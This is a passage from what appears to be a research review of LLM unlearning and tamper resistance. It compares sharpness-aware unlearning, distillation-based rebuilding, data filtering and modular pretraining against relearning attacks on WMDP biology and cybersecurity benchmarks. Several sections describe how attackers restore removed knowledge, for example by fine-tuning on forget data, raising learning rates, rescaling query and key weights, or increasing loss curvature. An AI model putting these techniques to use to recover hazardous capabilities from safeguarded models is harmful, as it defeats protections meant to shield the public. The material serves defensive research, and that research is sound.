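Paths between unlearned models may have a practical use. Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of five models on a path, the two endpoints and three evenly spaced models between them. This lowered WMDP accuracy from 24.1% for NPO alone to 21.5%, but the gain means little because the NPO model was already below chance. More interestingly, when they fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia text, the averaged model retained its unlearning much better than the ordinary NPO model did.

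Distance from the original weights may not be why the averaged model is more resistant. If the path is straight, the average of the five models is the midpoint of the line, which is no farther from the original than the more distant endpoint. If two unlearning runs move the weights an equal distance r in perpendicular directions, the midpoint is r/√2, or about 0.71r, from the original. The averaged model would then be closer to the original than either endpoint, even though it is more resistant.

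On a smooth curve, with the three models at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way along, the average works out as

0.375θ₁ + 0.25b + 0.375θ₂

The bend b was also trained to keep the forget loss high, so some of the extra resistance could come from additional unlearning. Cheng and Amiri instead attribute the resistance to a flatter loss around the averaged weights. Sharpness-aware unlearning aims to produce this flatness directly.

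### Is distance the cause?

Neither a large change in weights nor a high loss barrier is enough to show that a network has forgotten anything. Some rescalings move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes. Garipov and colleagues' two VGG-16 networks were 50 apart in weight space, and the straight line between such networks crosses a high loss barrier, yet both had learned from the same training images.

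Random noise can make a model look resistant to relearning. When Chen, Hsieh and colleagues trained the noisier of their two altered Qwen2.5 models further on the retain set, its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell by 2.7 points. The model would pass a test that checked only whether the score rose, even though the noise had hardly made it forget anything.

Distance may still predict resistance among models that have properly unlearned something. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tested this on TOFU with four gradient-based methods and two that set chosen weights to zero. They measured extraction strength, which is high if a model can complete an answer exactly after seeing only a little of it. The table shows their results for a Llama model with three billion weights, before and after further training on the forget and retain sets together. Usefulness is a combined score on other material,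 measured before the further training.

| Model | Weight distance | Extraction strength before | Extraction strength after | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | – | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gradient difference | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.36 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| RMU | 1.49 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| NPO | 1.51 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 162 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
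| Selective pruning | 192 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The further training included the forget set, but the control model in the first row learned very little from it, so most of the rise in the other rows must be recovery. RMU and NPO moved the weights almost the same distance, but recovery was far greater after RMU. Selective pruning moved the weights over a hundred times as far as NPO did, but still ended with a higher extraction strength.

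Across 30 such models of two sizes, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. Without the models made by forget-retain pruning, the researchers' own method, the correlation was only −0.10. With those models still excluded, it was slightly positive for the larger size.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues argue that whether unlearning lasts depends on which weights it changes. In most of a transformer's layers, each weight multiplies an incoming activation, and the gradient for that weight contains the same activation as a factor. If the activation is close to zero on the retain set, training on the retain set can hardly change the weight, so an unlearning change to that weight should last.

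They turned this into a score that measures how closely the pattern of squared weight changes matches the weights' importance for the forget set, minus how closely it matches their importance for the retain set. A weight w is important for the forget set if |w| × (activation on forget data / activation on retain data) is large, and for the retain set if the same product with the ratio reversed is large. The score's rank correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 without forget-retain pruning. It mainly separates pruning from the gradient-based methods, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't rank the gradient-based methods well against each other.

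The pruning method removes the weights that matter most for the forget set and least for the retain set. When the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model was trained on the retain set, the RMU version regained about 70% of the cybersecurity score it had lost, while the pruned version's score fell by another 1.2 points. But pruning had also damaged the model's general knowledge much more than RMU had. The argument about gradients is also weaker when the attacker has forget data, because that data activates the inputs again.

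Siddiqui and colleagues' results don't contradict these findings. Their most distant networks had also been trained for a long time on the retain set, so their experiments can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of rebuilding.

### Directions that relearning does not reverse

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, also conclude that direction matters, but they studied directions in a model's activations, not in its weights. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions, called components, along which the activations vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

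Unlearning mostly changed the activations along the dominant components. Relearning then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less of the change along minor components. The explanation that Xiao and colleagues offer is that dominant components are common to many different texts, so almost any similar training data pushes them back. They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change along component k that relearning reverses:

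share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If cσₖ²T is 3 for a dominant component, relearning reverses about 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, relearning reverses only 3% in the same number of steps, and would need a hundred times as many to reach 95%.

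The formula gives the share of the original change that survives, which doesn't depend on how large that change was. In this example, a change along the dominant component would have to be nearly 20 times as large as one along the minor component for the same amount to survive, and this ratio grows with every additional step of relearning. Moving the weights farther can therefore help a little, but much less than choosing a better direction. The derivation assumes that the model is roughly linear and that the relearning data has the same dominant components as the forget set.

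Minor Component Unlearning, the method they built on this, removes the average activation and the largest components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss mostly rewards changes along minor components. They tested it using Deeb and Roger's design, which retrains the model on some of the unlearned facts and tests it on others. The table shows accuracy on held-out WMDP cybersecurity questions. The base method, MLP breaking, trains the model's feed-forward layers to produce outputs unlike their original ones. Gradient filtering, an existing technique, removes dominant components from each unlearning update.

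| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With Minor Component Unlearning | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With gradient filtering | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The original model scored 57.6%. Minor Component Unlearning alone made only a small difference, and gradient filtering produced most of the improvement. Both techniques steer unlearning away from dominant components, so both results support the explanation. The combined method also preserved general knowledge well, scoring 64.7% on MMLU compared with 65.1% for the original model.

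Xiao and colleagues ran a control to test whether removing any large set of directions would have helped. They removed 32 middle-ranked components or 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, and kept everything else the same, including gradient filtering. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when they removed the dominant directions, 36.9% when they removed the middle-ranked ones, and 37.6% when they removed random ones. The last two figures are about the same as when they removed nothing. On the biology questions, where they removed eight directions, the corresponding figures were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%.

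## Does a flatter loss around the unlearned model protect it?

An unlearned model can be flat in two ways. Its general abilities may survive changes to the weights (a large capability region), or its forgetting may survive them (a large safeguard region). Only a large safeguard region directly protects unlearning. A large capability region may even help an attacker, who can change the weights further in search of the lost knowledge without breaking the model. Ordinary unlearning seems to leave models with a large capability region but a small safeguard region, since a few dozen steps of relearning can restore the knowledge while the model keeps working.

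### Training against the worst nearby weights

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to flatten the forget loss around the unlearned model using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Researchers first developed SAM to help models do well on new data. It trains a model to have a low loss even at the worst weights within a short distance of its own.

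Ordinary unlearning minimises F(θ) + λR(θ). Here R is the loss on the retain set, λ sets how much it counts, and F is the forgetting objective, which is low when the model has forgotten. (The forget loss in Cheng and Amiri's conditions ran the other way, with high values for a model that had forgotten.) Fan and colleagues changed the problem to

min over θ of { [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ) ] + λR(θ) }

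The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the weight change δ, with norm at most ρ, that most undoes the forgetting. The outer minimum represents the developer, who looks for weights where even that change undoes little of it. The min-max applies only to the forgetting objective, so the formula doesn't require the loss on general ability to be flat.

Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so SAM treats the slope as constant over the distance ρ. Each training step then has four parts:

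1. Compute the gradient of F on some text from the forget set.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ straight up that slope, so that δ = ρ∇F / ‖∇F‖.
3. Compute the gradient of F again at the shifted weights.
4. Return to the unshifted weights, add the gradient of λR there, and take an ordinary step down the combined slope.

With the same approximation, the worst value of F within the distance ρ is about F(θ) + ρ‖∇F(θ)‖, so SAM in effect penalises steep slopes. Suppose model A has F = 1.0 and a slope of 100, and model B has F = 1.2 and a slope of 10. With ρ = 0.01, the worst nearby value is 2.0 for A and 1.3 for B. A has forgotten slightly more, so it scores better under ordinary unlearning, but B scores better under SAM.

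Other researchers have adopted the method. For example, *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses it to remove hallucinations from models that handle both images and text.

### How much longer does the forgetting last?

Fan and colleagues tested SAM on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with the WMDP biology questions. They added SAM to three unlearning methods, fine-tuned the unlearned models on passages from the forget set, and averaged the results over five random selections of passages.

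They also tried four other ways to smooth NPO's forgetting objective. Random smoothing averages F over random noise in the weights instead of using the worst change. A gradient penalty explicitly adds ρ‖∇F‖ to the objective. Curvature regularisation penalises changes in the gradient over a short step. Weight averaging combines model versions saved during one unlearning run, whereas Cheng and Amiri averaged models along a path between two runs.

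The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, so lower is better for the defender. The MMLU scores are from before relearning.

| Method | After unlearning | After 20 passages | After 60 passages | After 20 passages, three times | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| NPO with random smoothing | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% | 41% |
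| NPO with curvature regularisation | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% | 43% |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% | 45% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% | 46% |
| Gradient difference | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% | 43% |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% | 46% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% | 57% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% | 57% |

Every kind of smoothing helped, and SAM helped NPO most. After 20 passages, NPO with SAM had regained 4 points and plain NPO had regained 17. But after 60 passages they had regained 29 and 37, so SAM delayed most of the recovery rather than preventing it.

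SAM protected less against varied relearning data than against repeated data. Training three times on 20 passages involves as much training as going through 60 passages once, and plain NPO ended at 63% accuracy either way. With SAM, accuracy reached only 41% after training on the repeated passages, but 55% after training on the 60 different ones. The additional passages may move the weights in directions that SAM didn't protect against.

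Random smoothing makes the forgetting tolerate average-case weight changes, while SAM aims to make it tolerate the worst case. They differed little after 60 different passages but a lot after the repeated ones, at 58% and 41%. That makes sense, since relearning follows the gradient rather than changing the weights at random.

SAM hardly helped RMU. Fan and colleagues point out that RMU changes only three of the model's 32 layers, while relearning can change all of them. When they searched for the worst weight change across the first seven layers instead of just those three, the forgetting lasted longer.

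The most resistant models were also less capable, scoring in the forties on MMLU compared with 57% for RMU. Lost capability alone can make a model seem resistant, but it doesn't explain SAM's benefit, since NPO scored nearly the same on MMLU with and without SAM.

SAM helped less on MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter novels. After relearning, the score for reciting the novels rose from 0 to 67.5 for the model unlearned with plain NPO and to 58.4 for the one unlearned with NPO and SAM. On the news articles, the scores reached 56.6 and 51.5, compared with 58.3 for the original model, so both unlearned models had recovered most of the text.

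### How far does the protection reach?

Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01, which is a very short distance for a model with seven billion weights. Chen and colleagues, who measured the basins in chat models, found that brief harmful fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5-7B by 0.071, and that a pass through a harmless instruction dataset moved it by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate. The shortest of these moves is seven times ρ. SAM may flatten the forgetting objective beyond the distance it trains on, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

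A larger ρ makes the unlearned model less useful. On the novels, raising it to 0.1 lowered the recitation score after relearning from 58.4 to 53.0, but knowledge of the retain set fell from 35.5 to 23.9, compared with 67.0 for the original model. Before relearning, the model still scored zero on both recitation and knowledge of the novels, so these figures don't support Fan and colleagues' statement that such a large ρ stops the model from forgetting effectively. Lowering ρ to 0.001 gave a recitation score of 70.9 after relearning, slightly worse than without SAM.

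It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from flatness. Fan and colleagues plotted the models' prediction loss on the forget set and found that it changed sharply around the NPO model's weights but much more smoothly with SAM. The retain-set plots hardly differed, which supports the idea that SAM flattens the loss related to forgetting rather than general ability. But the plots cover only two random directions in the weights, and an attacker would move the weights in other directions.

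SAM may also make the model forget more thoroughly. When Fan and colleagues used adversarial prompts to draw out the biology knowledge, plain NPO lost much of its effect, while NPO with SAM lost none. They compared each model's predictions with the original model's, token by token, and found that plain NPO had hardly changed the first few tokens of an answer, but NPO with SAM had changed those too. A model that had forgotten more would have more to relearn, however flat the loss around it was.

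### Retests by other groups

SAM made much less difference in a February 2026 comparison by Rosati and colleagues. They trained unlearned models on some WMDP biology questions until the models scored above 60% on others. Before this training, plain NPO scored 28.2% and NPO with SAM scored 27.5%. The table gives the averages for plain NPO, along with the standard deviations and the results with SAM.

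| Learning rate | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | not reached (50.6% ± 2.2) | not reached (45.6% ± 1.4) |
| Second | 66 ± 11 steps | 73 ± 11 steps |
| Third | 46 ± 11 steps | 46 ± 5 steps |
| Fourth | 40 steps | 43 ± 5 steps |
| Highest | 46 ± 25 steps | 63 ± 11 steps |

At the three middle rates, the averages differ by at most seven steps, which is too little to mean anything, especially as the researchers seem to have checked the score only every ten steps. The 17-step gap at the highest rate looks more promising but is smaller than the standard deviation of the plain NPO runs. The clearest difference is at the lowest rate, where the model with SAM ended five points lower and the runs varied little. Unlike the plain NPO model, it also ended below the unmodified model's starting score of 48%.

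These results don't directly contradict those of Fan and colleagues. Rosati and colleagues describe their models as versions of Llama, not Zephyr. Their models had also trained on several hundred questions by the time they passed 60%, compared with at most 60 passages in the earlier tests. In those tests, SAM's advantage shrank as the number of passages grew. A defence that slows learning from the first few dozen examples can therefore look strong in the earlier tests and nearly useless in Rosati and colleagues' longer one.

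Two other papers also report disappointing results for NPO with SAM. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model unlearned this way scored 15% on the facts it was meant to forget, and 58% after further training. The search for good SAM settings was small, so a better-tuned version might have resisted relearning for longer. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a "catastrophic collapse" when relearning followed NPO with SAM. In unlearning research, that phrase usually means that a model has lost its general abilities. If that happened here, the attacker got little of use from the model, but fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose might have broken it too.

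### Can the attacker just take larger steps?

Rosati and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that simply reducing the curvature of the loss is unlikely to work as a defence, because it allows an attacker to train with a higher learning rate. Gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high for the largest curvature of the loss, σmax. For a loss that curves upwards everywhere, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) put the limit at 2/σmax in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. Halving all the curvature therefore doubles the learning rate an attacker can use.

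The objection holds for a loss that becomes flatter in every direction, but flattening it only in the direction that brings the knowledge back could have a different effect. Suppose an attacker's loss has curvature 1 in that direction and curvature 100 in another. Training is stable at a learning rate of 0.01, and each step then covers 1% of the remaining distance to the knowledge. The attacker needs about 230 steps to cover 90% of the original distance.

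If the defender makes both directions 100 times flatter, the attacker can raise the learning rate to 1 and still cover 90% of the distance in about 230 steps. If the defender flattens only the direction that leads to the knowledge, the learning rate has to stay at 0.01 because the other direction is as steep as before, and covering the same distance takes about 23,000 steps.

SAM for unlearning is closer to this selective flattening, since it hardly changed the loss on the retain set in Fan and colleagues' plots. But the attacker's text is ordinary language, so the attacker's loss is probably still steep in many directions unrelated to the forgotten knowledge. The objection therefore doesn't rule SAM out, but it applies to any attacker who starts with an unnecessarily low learning rate and can raise it. This fits the retest, where SAM clearly helped only at the lowest rate.

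Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by starting from the attacker's loss. Their method penalises how much one step of length ρ would lower the loss on harmful data, which is about ρ times the length of that loss's gradient. If the attacker's loss is the negative of F, this is the same penalty that SAM adds. They combine it with training that increases the difference between the largest and smallest curvature, so that the attacker can't make up for a small gradient with a higher learning rate. They report that models trained this way resist relearning better after unlearning.

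Their theory also shows why a small gradient isn't enough on its own. For a loss L with lowest value L* and smallest curvature σmin, they prove that

L(θ) − L* ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖² / (2σmin)

With a gradient of length 0.1 and σmin = 1, the loss is at most 0.005 above its minimum, so the attacker has almost nothing left to learn. With the same gradient, the loss can be 5 above its minimum only if σmin is at most 0.001. A model can therefore be far from the knowledge and still have a flat loss only if the loss curves very weakly in some direction. The proof assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere, which isn't true of language models. The bound on the attacker's speed also depends on the gradients throughout training, not just at the start.

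Fan and colleagues derive their formula by assuming that the attacker's loss is the negative of F, but most attackers would use the ordinary next-token loss. NPO's objective levels off once the model is unlikely to produce the forget text, but the next-token loss can still be steep there. When Rosati and colleagues trained several protected models, including one unlearned with NPO, the gradients were often larger at first. In the runs where the protection held, the gradients later became very small and the loss stopped falling.

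Rosati and colleagues suspect that such models are slow to relearn because training gets stuck in locally flat directions, and they found this flatness easy to remove. In one set of runs, neither NPO model reached 60% within 510 steps. The version with SAM ended at 41% and plain NPO at 55%, a larger gap than in the main comparison. After the researchers raised the curvature of the loss around them, both models passed 60% in about 70 steps. Someone with the weights can change the curvature as well as fine-tune the model, so flatness offers little protection from an attacker who knows how to do this.

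### Training a model with noisy weights

Chen and colleagues flattened the loss for general ability instead. They trained a new version of their 127-million-weight GPT-2-style model. At every step, they added fresh Gaussian noise (σ = 0.01) to the weights, computed the gradient at the noisy weights, and used it to update the clean ones. The model therefore learned to predict text well throughout the neighbourhood of its weights.

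Training with noise widened the basin considerably. Adding noise with σ = 0.035 to the weights raised the noise-trained model's loss on general web text from 3.11 to 3.52, compared with 7.41 for the ordinary model under the same noise. The noise-trained model was slightly worse before the noise was added, but Chen and colleagues report that longer training narrowed this gap.

The wider basin also reduced forgetting during later fine-tuning. In a longer experiment, both kinds of model trained for 300,000 steps before being fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of harmless instructions. Fine-tuning raised the loss on web text from 2.94 to 3.49 in the ordinary model and from 2.97 to 3.37 in the noise-trained one.

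They repeated the comparison with other fine-tuning data and added a model pretrained with SAM. Here SAM flattened the loss on general text rather than a forgetting objective. The table shows the loss on web text as fine-tuning on maths problems moved the models away from their starting weights.

| Distance moved | Ordinary training | SAM | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | 3.08 | 3.11 |
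| 1.1 | 4.27 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| 2.3 | 5.99 | 3.66 | 3.56 |
| 3.9 | 7.64 | 5.88 | 4.57 |

SAM worked slightly better over short distances and noise training over longer ones. Both worked far better than ordinary training. SAM needed about twice as much computation as noise training.

Chen and colleagues treat the damage from random noise as an upper limit on the damage from harmless fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is supposed to improve the model. Their figures contradict this for changes of the same size. Noise with σ = 0.01 moved the weights a distance of about 113 and raised the ordinary model's loss to only 3.13. Fine-tuning on maths moved them 1.1, about a hundredth as far, but raised the loss to 4.27.

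Tolerance to weight noise didn't reliably predict which model would forget least, either. Another model, trained with mild random noise in its activations, tolerated weight noise better than the ordinary model, with a loss of 4.97 at σ = 0.035. But after maths fine-tuning moved its weights by 3.9, its loss on web text was 11.79, compared with 7.64 for the ordinary model.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that training can make a small model's existing abilities less vulnerable to accidental damage. If the same were true of refusals, someone who fine-tuned a model to tutor maths would be less likely to weaken its safeguards by mistake. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, because their model had no safety training to lose. They also expect wider basins to reduce the harm from adversarial fine-tuning, but they fine-tuned their model only on harmless data.

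One of Chen and colleagues' results suggests that a wide basin might even help an attacker. Their noise-trained model learned the Alpaca instructions almost as fast as the ordinary model while forgetting less of what it already knew. They present this as an advantage, and for most users it is. But answering harmful requests is also a new task, and a model that learns it almost as fast while keeping its other abilities is more useful to an attacker. To protect a safeguard, a developer would have to apply the noise to the safeguard's own training objective. Random smoothing of NPO does this for unlearning, and after 60 passages it left accuracy on the biology questions at 59%, compared with 63% for plain NPO.

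## Do rebuilding the model and filtering its training data last longer?

Like most methods discussed so far, smoothing the loss adjusts the weights of a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. A developer can instead build a model whose weights never held that knowledge, either by training a new model to imitate an unlearned one or by keeping the relevant text out of pretraining. Both approaches require more resources than ordinary unlearning, but their effects last longer in most tests.

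### Copying only what an unlearned model does

Distillation trains one model, the student, to give the same next-token probabilities as another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) used distillation to test whether unlearning lasts if the model's behaviour is perfect. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text and treated Korean as the ability to remove. A second model with the same design was trained only on the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until those predictions hardly differed.

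The bilingual model had now unlearned Korean about as well as any method could, judging by its outputs. But when the researchers fine-tuned it and its English-only teacher on Korean text, it relearned Korean much faster than the teacher learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same teacher, learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the abilities to be removed were multiplication and division.

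The starting weights probably explain the difference. As in ordinary unlearning, the bilingual model's Korean was suppressed rather than removed. A student with random weights starts with no Korean and can learn almost none by imitating a teacher that shows none.

No developer has an ideal teacher like this, so Lee and colleagues also made teachers by unlearning with gradient difference, RMU, or a method that pushes predictions on the forget set towards equal probabilities for every token. The students relearned more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A student can pick up whatever its teacher still shows, and the improvement was smaller for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the best teacher.

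Companies already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and for them it would cost little extra to unlearn the teacher first.

### Damaging the weights on purpose

For everyone else, training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights

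Setting α to 0 leaves the copy undamaged, and setting both α and β to 1 makes it start from scratch. They then distilled the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy, stopping when the copy reached 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted tasks or had gone through the training data once. They call the method UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs".

The more the model was damaged, the longer it took to repair and the longer the unlearning lasted. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because distillation runs on unlabelled text, whereas filtering requires a label for every document.

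The amount of damage needed depended on the task. An α of 0.2 helped noticeably with Korean, but α had to reach about 0.55 for arithmetic. A model that tolerates large weight changes presumably needs heavier damage, because a damaged copy that still works leaves little to rebuild.

The random part of the damage mattered much less than α. Setting β to zero, which only shrinks the weights, also worked. With α = 0.25 and β = 0, every weight shrinks to three quarters of its value. This moves the model by a quarter of the length of its weight vector, at least three times the relative distance moved by the two fine-tuned models described earlier. But dividing every weight by 0.75 would restore the unlearned model exactly, so the shrinking erases nothing by itself and the lasting effect must come from the repair. This supports the suspicion that rebuilding, rather than distance, made unlearning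 last in the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues damaged with noise and then trained on the retain set.

The results on a real language model were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B with the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, and the unlearning withstood seven kinds of relearning better than before. But the MMLU score fell by almost 5% on average, and other methods balanced resistance and usefulness about as well. The researchers attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. The claim that this method can match full retraining therefore rests on results from small models, and in the language experiment half of the training data was text to forget.

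### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

The most direct way to build a model without some piece of knowledge is to remove the relevant documents before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology related to weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the text in up to two stages. The first stage checked each document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The second stage used a small classifier to select which of the other documents to discard.

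The stronger of their two filters skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search had flagged. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a final phase of higher-quality text. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training.

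O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the filtered models. They measured the loss of hazardous knowledge on selected WMDP questions, because a model can score 46% on the full biology test just by choosing the longest answer. One selection left out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another, the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models scored no better than guessing.

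They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. The filtered models did worse against attacks on their internal activations, which raised their scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions but not on the version that hid the answer choices.

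### Two retests of the filtered model

Rosati and colleagues included the strongly filtered model in their February 2026 comparison, which measured how many training steps each model needed to pass 60% on the WMDP biology questions. The filtered model started at 40.8%. At the second-highest learning rate, it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, while every unlearned model passed 60% in an average of 70 steps or fewer. But at the highest rate, the filtered model passed 60% after an average of 126 steps, compared with 20 to 66 for the unlearned models.

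The comparison is hard to interpret because the filtered model, unlike the others, is not a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It started with a higher score than any unlearned model and so had less to gain, which makes its slow progress more impressive. But it may learn every subject more slowly than Llama does. The comparison omits the three lower learning rates for the filtered model because its unfiltered counterpart hardly learns at them.

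The same model resisted 10,000 steps in the study by O'Brien and colleagues but only 126 in the one by Rosati and colleagues. Rosati and colleagues used a higher learning rate and trained the model on test questions, which also teach a model how to answer such questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used scientific papers.

A second retest compared the filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled each model's query and key weights, which leaves the outputs unchanged but affects how quickly fine-tuning works. They then trained all the versions on biology questions for 293 steps, three times each.

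| Model | Median steps to 60% on the training questions | Final score on the training questions | Final score on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the weights removed most of the filtered model's apparent resistance, and gave the unfiltered model as much resistance as filtering had provided. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once weight scaling is taken into account.

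The experiment doesn't quite establish that. It compares a filtered model made to learn faster with an unfiltered model left as it was, and the filtered one still scored six points lower on new questions. With three runs each and standard deviations of two to five points, that gap could reflect either chance or knowledge the filtered model lacked. A fairer test would make both models learn as fast as they can before comparing them. The results show that the number of training steps a model withstands isn't a reliable measure of what it knows, because a change that neither adds nor removes knowledge can alter that number considerably.

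### When the labels miss something

Filtering works only as well as the labels used to choose what to remove. Sentences that should be removed often appear in documents about something else, so a filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard a lot of harmless text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled individual tokens instead. The more effective of their two versions replaced each unwanted token with a placeholder that the model never had to predict. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

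The advantage carried over to relearning. The largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model unlearned with RMU to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model, while a document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. Rathi and Radford also found that labelling errors weaken token filtering considerably, although a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by removing more text.

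Another approach keeps the unwanted text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to weights that the developer can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small group of weights for the unwanted subject and treat each kind of text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the other weights learn to work without them.
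- Text without a clear label changes all the weights.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The developer chooses these weights in advance, rather than searching for them afterwards as in pruning, and trains the model to tolerate their deletion.

The reserved weights also absorb much of what the model learns from unwanted text that the labels miss. Once these weights hold most of the knowledge of a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mainly changes them and has less effect on the others. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. In one run, the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens, all of which a filter using the same labels would have left in the training data. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model predicted Spanish only as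 well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the number missed. The leakage into the remaining weights shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to bring its predictions of biology text back to the level of an unfiltered model. A model trained without biology articles took 325 steps, one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well took 350, and one unlearned with RMU took 50. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by about 5%. These models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP.

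In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models with up to five billion weights. For each subject, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, they added a small module to every layer. Deleting a subject's modules produced a model much like one trained without that subject. One training run could therefore replace the five that filtering would need to produce five versions of the model. The method also removed knowledge far better than filtering when only some of the data had labels.

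In Roland and colleagues' tests, the models resisted relearning about as well as models trained on filtered data. But the tests used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the knowledge. A developer would also have to delete the modules before publishing the weights.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that did not learn a fact in training can still use it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. Their filtered models did well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

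How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs help with. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if the attacker needs help combining many documents or applying them to a practical problem.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that a model can learn tendencies such as rudeness, or willingness to help with harmful requests, from almost any text because these tendencies require no precise knowledge.

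A filtered model might also fail to recognise the requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. The model trained with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtering method can therefore make later refusal training easier or harder.

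### The cost of learning from scratch

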